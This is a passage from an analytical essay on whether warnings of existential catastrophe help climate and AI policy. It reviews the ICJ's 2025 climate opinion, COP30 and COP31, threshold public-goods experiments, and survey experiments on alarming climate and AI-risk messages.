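Critics of the essay thought it discarded a useful tool. In the blog post *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, Dierickx (2019) objected that both the climate talks and the protest movements rely on a temperature target, and dismissed the essay's arguments as fairly conservative. Physics gives this objection some support, because if a temperature limit implies a fixed emissions budget, anyone who accepts the limit must also accept that emissions have to reach net zero by some date. Refusing to name that date makes the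 goal harder to act on.

Deadlines also help negotiators. A government can gain by waiting to see what others offer, and a fixed meeting that leaders will attend makes waiting more embarrassing. Governments gave themselves until 2015 to reach a new agreement and met that deadline. The Montreal Protocol worked by setting phase-out dates that companies could plan around. The Paris Agreement's five-year schedule for pledges lets anyone see which countries are late. Most were late in 2025, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, and some had still not submitted a pledge when that year's conference began. The late countries faced public criticism but no penalty.

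Critics and defenders of climate deadlines are partly discussing different kinds of deadline. A phase-out date is a promise, and observers can check whether a government keeps it. "Twelve years to save the planet" is a prediction about nature that assigns no one a task, so no one can be held responsible for missing it. Brown conflated the two when he treated the opening of the Copenhagen conference as the moment that would decide the climate's future. The conference was a real deadline for negotiators, but the climate depends on total emissions rather than the date of a conference.

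### "Existential" in the world court

The 1.5°C goal gained legal weight on 23 July 2025, when the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an opinion on what states must do about climate change. The case began with a campaign by young people in the Pacific. Vanuatu took up the cause, and in 2023 the General Assembly requested the opinion without opposition. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) reports that 96 states and 11 international organizations took part in the hearings, and that the number of written statements was a record.

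After listing rising seas, extreme weather and harm to health, the judges refer to an "urgent and existential threat". Near the end of the opinion, they describe "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life". Taken literally, this language goes beyond the evidence they cite. The opinion cites IPCC findings on the high vulnerability of billions of people and the extinction of some species, but not on human extinction. "Existential" was more accurate for some of the island states that came before the Court.

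The Court's formal conclusions rest on treaties and on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, and the word "existential" does not appear in them. The judges' view of the danger still affected the law. A state must take reasonable care, or "due diligence", to prevent serious harm to the environment, and the judges held that this standard is strict because the risk to the climate is well established, universal and urgent. The judges, including those from the United States, China and India, reached their conclusions unanimously.

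The Court treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. It held that countries are not entirely free to choose their pledges, which must together be capable of meeting that goal. It also held that states have duties under customary law even if they leave the climate treaties. Despite what rich countries had secured in Paris, a state that breaks its duties may owe compensation if a victim can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. This will be difficult because every country's emissions mix in the same atmosphere. The islands' 2009 slogan had become part of a legal test, but states could still ignore that test because the opinion is not binding and the ICJ can judge a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction.

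The judges thought that international law had an important "but ultimately limited role" and that a lasting solution depended on human will. The next vote in the General Assembly supported this view. In May 2026 Vanuatu and its allies put forward a resolution to follow up the opinion. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that pressure from major emitters had weakened the text. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those voting against. No state had opposed the request for the Court's opinion three years earlier.

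### The American exit and the conferences of 2025 and 2026

By then the United States was leaving the climate treaties. A formal United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the date the country's exit from the Paris Agreement took effect. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had announced that the country would also leave 66 international organizations and agreements. These included the IPCC and the 1992 convention itself, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention.

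In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House said that many of the bodies promoted policies that "conflict with U.S. sovereignty and economic strength". It did not argue about how many years were left. The UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, answered in similar terms in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), warning of damage to American jobs and living standards and saying that the treaties had been entirely in the country's interest. He evidently thought this argument was more likely to persuade its audience than an appeal to humanity's survival.

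Stiell had spoken differently two months earlier, at the end of COP30 in Belém, Brazil. He told delegates that 194 countries were "keeping humanity in the fight for a livable planet" and were determined to limit warming to 1.5°C (UN News, 2025). The results were more modest. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) lists a voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels and a goal of tripling finance for adaptation. WRI, an environmental research institute, reports that opposition from oil-producing states kept plans to end fossil fuel use and deforestation out of the final decision. Negotiators had also become more hostile to one another. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* attributes this largely to a growing emphasis on national sovereignty, so the White House was expressing an extreme form of a more common attitude.

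COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. The United States was officially absent for the second year running. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American governors and members of Congress attended, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's elections, and promised that their country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility". A country that can leave and rejoin with each change of president gives others a weak reason to accept costs of their own.

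Accounts of the failure in Antalya differ. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours because it did not refer clearly to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Writing for the Third World Network, a group that often criticizes rich countries, Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels", and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Governments had already endorsed such a transition in 2023, so the dispute was over whether to repeat that endorsement.

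Both accounts describe governments that preferred no text to a weak one. Tuvalu had made the same choice in 2009. Britain, which under Brown had wanted a deal that year and accepted a poor one, was among those refusing in 2026. Delegates still agreed on 36 other items, including a new board for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Stiell said there was room to reform the UN climate process, but negotiators could not reach consensus on how the convention makes decisions, and the question moved to the following year's agenda.

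## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared catastrophe

Economists have a reason to think that a line such as 1.5°C could help governments cooperate, whatever its effect on public opinion. If disaster is certain when joint effort falls below a known level, a government that withholds its share also brings the disaster on itself. Since 2008 researchers have tested this idea by paying people to play games in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a loss. Most of these games contain no speeches or slogans. They show when people who believed in a point of no return would have a reason to act.

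### Why a known threshold helps

Suppose N players each decide how many units to contribute to a common effort. A unit costs the contributor c and gives every player, including the contributor, a benefit b. If c is more than b but less than N times b, this is an ordinary collective action problem. Now suppose there is also a threshold, so that every player loses X if the total falls short of Q units.

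If everyone knows the threshold Q and the players share the work equally, each contributes Q/N units. A player who contributes nothing saves c on each of those units but gives up b, for a net saving of (c − b)Q/N. The group then misses the threshold, and the player loses X. Nobody gains by contributing less as long as (c − b)Q/N is no more than X.

It can also be stable for everyone to contribute nothing, because no player can reach the threshold alone. The players therefore have a coordination problem: each will contribute a fair share if confident that the others will. A treaty can give them that confidence. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Barrett (2013) argues that the threat of catastrophe itself then enforces the agreement to avoid it.

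The incentive changes if the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range W units wide, with every point equally likely. Each extra unit within the range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, which is worth X/W to the contributor. Including the direct benefit b, a player gains by contributing the unit only if b + X/W is more than its cost c. When W is large, a single unit is very unlikely to prevent the disaster, so players again have an incentive to free-ride. The group may still do best by contributing up to the top of the range, since each unit protects all N players.

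In an experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), ten players each had €11 to contribute by buying poker chips, plus a €20 reserve to cover losses. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The group could buy at most 100 of the cheaper chips.

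Each player's equal share of the 150-chip threshold is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which together cost €6. A player who bought none would save the €6 but lose €0.75 in benefits. This net saving of €5.25 is far below the €15 loss, so reaching the threshold is stable. (Because chips have two prices, the net saving is used here instead of (c − b)Q/N.) If all ten players buy their share, each ends with €12.50 plus the reserve. If nobody buys any, the loss uses up each player's €11 and takes €4 from the reserve.

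If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra expensive chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, worth €0.15 to each player, and pays each player €0.05 directly. The buyer therefore spends €1 to get €0.20. No selfish player buys expensive chips, and without them the group cannot get past 100. Below 100, even a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05, so selfish players should contribute nothing. Yet each expensive chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips.

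### Groups that could not talk

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known early version of the game in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, the players contributed €0, €2 or €4 without communicating. If a group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A player who gave €2 a round in a successful group kept €20, while players in a group that gave nothing would keep an average of only €4 each. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

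Other groups played with a lower chance of loss. One group in ten succeeded when the chance was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. Failure was reasonable in the 10 percent game, because players who gave nothing would keep €36 on average. Players had to believe the danger was serious enough to justify the cost of preventing it, and half the groups failed even when the danger clearly justified that cost.

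Barrett attributes the failures to a lack of communication between players, and shows how a treaty could have prevented them. Suppose all six players agree to pay €20 each and one withdraws. The other five can cut their combined payment to €84, leaving the sixth to pay the remaining €36. Paying it would leave that player with a certain €4, which is no worse on average than a 10 percent chance of keeping €40. A player who withdraws therefore ends up with €4 instead of €20, so nobody has a reason to withdraw. The argument assumes that the five can commit themselves first and that the sixth believes them, and both conditions would be hard for governments to meet.

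### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and formed 40 groups, ten for each version of the game. They let players communicate before buying chips. Each player made a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding pledge of a personal contribution. The instructions did not mention the climate. When the loss or the threshold was uncertain, a computerized spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed.

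| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposed total | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions roughly in half. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. Many players bought their ten cheap chips, which was less selfish than the theory predicts, but hardly anyone bought many more. Two groups that knew the threshold also failed, each because one player gave far less than promised.

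Almost all players who knew the threshold (98 percent) gave at least what they had pledged, but most of those who didn't know it gave less than they had pledged (82 percent with a fixed loss and 75 percent with an uncertain one). Yet the players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher totals than those who did. In a questionnaire, they explained that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute, and some had avoided proposing the full 200 because a lower figure seemed more credible. Ambitious targets are thus poor evidence that a group is cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord, whose signatories had endorsed 2°C and then pledged too little to meet it. The high cost of cutting emissions could also explain that gap.

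A further experiment, in Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how precisely players must know the threshold. With these prices, an extra expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than X/(c − b) = 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The experiment compared ranges narrower and wider than this, again with ten groups of ten for each.

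| Threshold (chips) | Buyer's return on an extra €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range by only five chips at each end removed all chance of success, as the theory predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match the 2012 results, which suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg reused those groups. If so, the new evidence comes from 30 groups.

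### Warnings that arrive halfway

Governments negotiate repeatedly, and scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world gets closer to it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) built both features into Milinski's ten-round game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, divided them into groups of six and gave each player $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a surprise warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range.

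Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 90 percent of the time. Groups told only the full range of possible thresholds had an average chance of 42 percent, and those warned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did no better, at 38 percent. A more precise warning, of $108 to $132, raised the chance to 61 percent. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement could have been luck, but groups given the precise warning contributed clearly more than groups given none. Even with the precise warning, most groups stopped near the middle of the range. A total of $22 from each player would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups raised enough.

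The 42 percent figure has a different cause from the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found, although it looks like a milder form of it. These players cooperated quite well but still faced a probable disaster, because they could be sure of safety only by giving up all their money. The best plan for the group as a whole was to raise about $107 and accept the remaining risk. The groups raised $101 on average, whereas purely self-interested players would have been expected to raise about $11.

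A larger follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, also found that cost mattered. They recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups for each of six versions of the game. Every player had 40 tokens and would lose 90 percent of whatever they kept if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the threshold was known to be exactly 100 tokens, half the group's total, every group reached it. When it was known to be exactly 150, only 64 percent did, so knowing the threshold did not guarantee success. Contributing a fair share of the 150 left a player with 10 tokens, compared with 4 for someone who gave nothing in a group that failed. Cooperating still left players better off, but by much less than at the lower threshold.

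Some groups in the follow-up were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They gave much more after the warning, but only 28 percent of groups reached 150 when it was moderately precise and 36 percent when it was very precise. These rates were not reliably higher than among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. The rules left little room to catch up, since a group that had given 60 tokens by the halfway point needed to give 90 of the 100 it could still contribute. Countries that have already built power stations and factories may find it similarly hard to catch up.

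### What a speaker would have to convey

In the laboratory, an experimenter gives all players the same target and will certainly take their money if they miss it. A head of government who announces a point of no return has none of these advantages. For the announcement to have the same effect, the figure has to be precise, and other governments have to believe it and know that the rest believe it too. The slogan of "twelve years" to save the planet was precise, but the scientists it relied on had not found an abrupt threshold at that date.

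Disagreement about the odds makes cooperation even harder. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and groups did worst when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Governments that consult different experts are usually in that position. Opponents of a treaty can add to the uncertainty, and they may be able to block agreement just by spreading doubt about where the danger begins. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) counts the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among these dilemmas, and treats misinformation as a separate and arguably more pressing source of uncertainty about thresholds.

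Making the disaster sound worse is much less effective than locating the threshold. In the game with a range of 100 to 200 chips, the loss would have to rise from €15 to more than €95 before an expensive chip paid for itself. A speaker would have to make the danger seem more than six times as bad to match the effect of scientists narrowing the threshold to a range 15 chips wide. This conclusion rests more on arithmetic than on direct evidence, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied how certain the loss was but kept its average at €15, so they did not test whether a much larger loss would restore cooperation. Milinski's results also show that a more serious danger helps when people would otherwise think prevention not worth the money.

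Barrett doubts that even a danger described as existential carries an infinite loss. Barrett accepts that if it did, each country would gain by doing all it could to prevent it, whether or not others joined in, and no treaty would be necessary. But an infinite loss would imply that a single life has infinite value, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out, and people do not behave as if they believed that. Governments' failure to put their economies on a war footing suggests that they do not see the stakes as unlimited either, whatever their leaders say.

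Even a vague warning can be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another Barrett–Dannenberg experiment, in which groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than groups facing only gradual damage. Emotional appeals may also help, at least among people already willing to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could express their feelings and expectations. Cooperative players kept cooperating after setbacks, but committed free riders did not change their behaviour.

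Governments can also create a penalty, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that if a country would lose more from trade restrictions than it would gain by free-riding, joining becomes a coordination problem again, and nobody needs to know where the natural threshold lies. Their second example is a treaty that reduced oil spills by setting technical standards for tankers. Adopting the standards became more worthwhile for each country as others did so. Governments can also define a precise trigger for talks, as in a 2026 proposal to convene states when AI systems reach certain capabilities. But crossing a threshold set by people brings no automatic loss, so governments would still have to enforce it.

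### Students, small sums and real governments

The conditions for cooperation in these games depend on the size of the loss relative to the cost of contributing, so they would be the same if every sum were multiplied by a billion. The tiny stakes therefore matter less than whether the experimenters chose a realistic ratio. If a catastrophe would cost a country thousands of times more than preventing it, governments could tolerate far more uncertainty than the Magdeburg students did. Nobody knows the real ratio for climate change, let alone for AI.

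Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* Of these, 92 used only students, and only 21 included groups of special interest, such as climate policymakers or people in affected communities. Hurlstone's follow-up used online adults who averaged about 40 years old, and uncertainty also reduced their contributions when the threshold was high, but not when it was low. The finding is therefore not limited to students, but it does depend on how researchers set up the game.

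Real countries are also unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues tested the effect of inequality, using groups of three rich and three poor players. For three rounds a computer made the poor players pay the maximum and the rich pay nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still paid much less. Allowing everyone to make non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of avoiding the catastrophe, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to trust them. Inequality makes agreement harder but not impossible, and promises matter more than they do in a group of equals.

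Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) added a simple form of domestic politics in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* by having players elect people to decide for them. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who contributed least and held back until fairer players made up most of the shortfall. The groups could still avoid disaster. Even a public that fully believed in the danger might therefore choose a leader who tried to make other countries contribute more.

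Martin and colleagues think threshold games represent treaty negotiations well, but everyday choices about travel or food much less well. They object that the games usually treat disaster as all or nothing, while climate damage is already happening and gets worse by degrees. They also note two studies in which cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether the same people would pay for real emissions cuts. About half of the studies told players the game was about climate change and 51 used neutral wording, but they found none that compared the two directly. The games therefore provide good evidence about how the structure of a danger affects cooperation, but almost none about whether describing the same danger differently would change what people do.

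## Survey experiments on alarming messages about climate and AI

Survey researchers describe the same danger to different people in different words, whereas designers of threshold games vary the danger and keep its description fixed. In the simplest survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns some people to read a message and others to read nothing, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the message.

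Survey experiments need many participants to detect a small effect. Suppose 60 percent of people who read nothing support a carbon tax, compared with 64 percent of those who read a warning. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen even if the warning had no effect. With 5,000 in each group, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Many effects in this field are about this size or smaller, so a small study can easily miss a real effect or report one that isn't there.

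Researchers usually measure concern about the danger, support for a policy, or willingness to act, for example by signing a petition. A few measure behaviour that requires money or effort. A message can increase concern without changing support for a policy such as a tax, and none of these outcomes measures whether governments will sign an agreement.

### Urgency and threat in climate messages

In *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021) tested something close to the decisive-moment frame on 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. Changing how a message presented the timing of climate change increased neither support for policies nor feelings of dread. People who already saw the problem as urgent were more likely to support cheap policies, but not costly ones that would visibly change how they lived.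 Information about how changes in consumption can reduce emissions did increase support for costly policies. This fits the earlier suggestion that the public lacks a believable solution more than a warning.

At first sight, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022) found the opposite about urgency in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*. In October 2020 they showed 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States pairs of short statements about climate change. Each presented either a threat or an opportunity, concerned one of four themes, described effects on a person, community, country or the world, and placed those effects now, in 2030 or in 2050. That made 96 possible statements. Participants chose which statement in each pair would make them more likely to support climate policies. If a feature made no difference, statements with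 it would win about half their comparisons.

Statements about effects happening now did better than statements about 2050 everywhere except China, where timing made no clear difference. Describing effects on the whole world helped everywhere except the United States, which is encouraging for speakers who appeal on behalf of humanity. Messages about opportunity did better than messages about threat in China, Britain and the United States, but worse in Germany, and there was no clear difference in India. Positive messages had a larger advantage among people who were not worried about climate change.

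Migration was the only theme that reduced a statement's chances in all five countries. Margaret Beckett had cited migration as one of the causes of conflict when she brought climate change to the Security Council in 2007. An argument designed for diplomats may therefore work poorly with voters.

In the two experiments on timing, Rinscheid and Fesenfeld measured support for policies, whereas Dasandi and colleagues asked people to choose between messages. A message could win most of these comparisons while barely raising support, or even reducing it, if the alternatives did worse. Dasandi and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who would pay nothing for climate policy, and the results hardly changed. This makes the ranking of messages more reliable, but does not show that any message increased support. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. Rinscheid and Fesenfeld's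 experiment is the better guide to whether urgency increases support for a policy, and it found no effect.

Calling climate change a crisis also seems to add little. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested two messages on 10,527 people. The first explained that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and the second added that they also agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected many people's beliefs about what scientists think and slightly increased their belief in climate change. The second worked equally well.

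### Why the average effect is small

The strongest designs are "megastudies", which test many messages at once against the same control group. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

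Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes how nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message meant to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points. But no message increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. The alarming message did little beyond increasing sharing, which resembles the gap between attention and commitment in climate diplomacy.

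Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) studied public, political and financial advocacy in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They gave 31,324 Americans one of 17 short exercises, such as writing about patriotic reasons to protect the environment. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages move people to act together.

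One reason for the small effects is that people already know the arguments. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* reports two experiments on 1,664 Americans, who read that climate policy would reduce climate risks, create jobs, build communities or protect health. The justification made no reliable difference to their support, even among sceptics. The paper argues that years of claims and counterclaims had "pre-treated" participants, and that studies which find no effect often go unpublished. It recommends keeping the familiar argument about risk, since the alternatives were no better. However, the experiments give no evidence that the risk argument works either, because they compared it only with other arguments.

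Opposite reactions to a message can also cancel out. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people in six European countries to rate three EU energy policies from 1 to 7. Half first read about floods, droughts and food prices, and the other half about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to secure energy supplies. Average support was 4.76 in the climate group and 4.79 in the energy-security group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

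A frame's average effect is the sum of its effects on each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. If a climate frame raised support by 0.3 points among a quarter of people and lowered it by 0.1 among the rest, the average would not change. Lindahl and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compared with the energy-security introduction, the climate one increased support among people who considered climate change the most important recent crisis and reduced it among those who chose immigration or the economy. A politician could therefore use a frame to change who supports a policy without changing the number of supporters.

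Among those who read the climate introduction, people who put climate first gave the policies an average of 5.56, against 4.53 for everyone else. This is one of the headline results, but it is weaker than it looks because the two groups are different kinds of people who would probably have disagreed whatever they had read. Comparing the two introductions within each group gives better evidence, though it cannot show whether either introduction was better than none, because everyone read one.

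Some reactions to climate messages are hard to predict. *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* sorted Canadians surveyed in 2017 into five groups, from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive". When a proposed carbon tax was low, messages about investing in solutions and about relative prices made the Alarmed like it less.

Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. Walgrave and Soontjens's *How Competing Climate Frames Shape Public Support for Climate Action* tested six arguments from European party manifestos on 2,000 Belgian adults. Three encouraged climate action, including one about catastrophe, and three discouraged it, including one about economic disaster. In the preliminary results, a single argument tended to move support in the direction it advocated. When people read opposing arguments together, the effects were generally weaker but did not always disappear. Experiments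 that present a warning by itself therefore probably overstate its effect in a political campaign.

### Messages sent to politicians

Treaties depend on politicians, who seldom take part in surveys. Researchers in Canada instead studied the tweets of 335 members of Parliament in an experiment on emails from constituents. *Tweets, emails or hand-written notes*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, explains that the emails asked members to post a message on Twitter calling climate change a significant threat to public health and thanking young people for voicing their concern. The researchers then collected 18,776 tweets. *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change* reports no overall increase in pro-climate tweets from members who received the emails, and only one member posted the suggested text.

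The experiment shows that a generic email campaign puts little pressure on politicians, even when doing what it asks takes almost no effort. The researchers did not compare an alarming email with a calmer one, so the result does not show that politicians ignore alarm. A member who ignored the request might still have voted for a climate law.

Other experiments did vary the message. In each of four trials, researchers emailed a climate fact sheet to more than 6,600 American policymakers. More recipients opened the fact sheet when the email was plain than when it used emotional language, emphasized numbers or appealed to social norms. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate* describes an experiment that invited 5,298 local politicians in six Western countries to a webinar on climate solutions. Some invitations included data on local opinion about the climate, and these data made politicians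 more responsive to public preferences.

These results suggest that politicians respond more to evidence about their voters than to emotional appeals, although opening an email or an invitation is a much smaller step than ratifying a treaty. If so, alarming messages would have to change public opinion before they could influence politicians, and the surveys show that a single message changes it very little.

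### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Warnings about AI face an objection that climate warnings do not. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics worry that speculation about extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and that this benefits the companies responsible for them.

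*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims within the objection that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms. For the objection to hold, such talk would have to let technology executives dominate policy debates or steer them towards the future, and this would then have to reduce efforts against present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction could occur if speakers discussed only abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms. But it finds that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

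Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw public attention away from immediate harms, as critics fear. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, either all about catastrophe, all about immediate harms, or all about benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

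The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi had tested many predictions, some of which would appear true by chance, they applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly failed. In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose slightly, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect on individuals unlikely, but a small one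 remains possible.

The critics' concern is also partly about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Experiments with headlines can't settle whether this happens, so researchers would need to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time as attention to existential risk grew.

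### Fear, hope and the weakest message

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article concentrates on how people rated the risks and benefits of AI. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) also reports results for policy support, from an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation. The experiment randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The first article dwelt on the dangers, the second emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

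The frightening article increased people's sense of danger most, even though they found it less credible than the hopeful one. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent in the control group. The frightening article also led to the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Its readers had more confidence that regulation would work, which helps explain why it could raise support for the agency as much as the frightening article did while causing less fear.

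Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could also explain the results. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risks, provided part of the funding. But the experiment had a control group and random assignment, so it is better evidence than most studies that advocacy groups cite.

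Warnings that AI will arrive soon seem to have less effect. The political scientists Menon and Zhang gave Americans shorter or longer timelines for when AI could take people's jobs. They conclude in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* that public expectations "appear remarkably stable". According to ScienceBlog, a warning about timing may not be enough to win support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Rinscheid and Fesenfeld found something similar for climate change, although losing a job is not an existential risk.

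In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach the most pessimistic conclusion about existential warnings. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the most receptive group, existential risk ranked fourth out of six.

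Trippenbach and colleagues' method cannot support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. It ranks messages against one another and has no control group, so the lowest-ranked theme might still move people more than no message would. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner might say, and one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, so they have a reason to care about getting the answer right but also a strategy to promote.

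Their result is compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi and of Johanna. A warning about catastrophe raises concern compared with no message, but it is less compelling than a message about a child or a job. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether a president should mention extinction at all, and the second is useful to campaigners who must choose one message to advertise.

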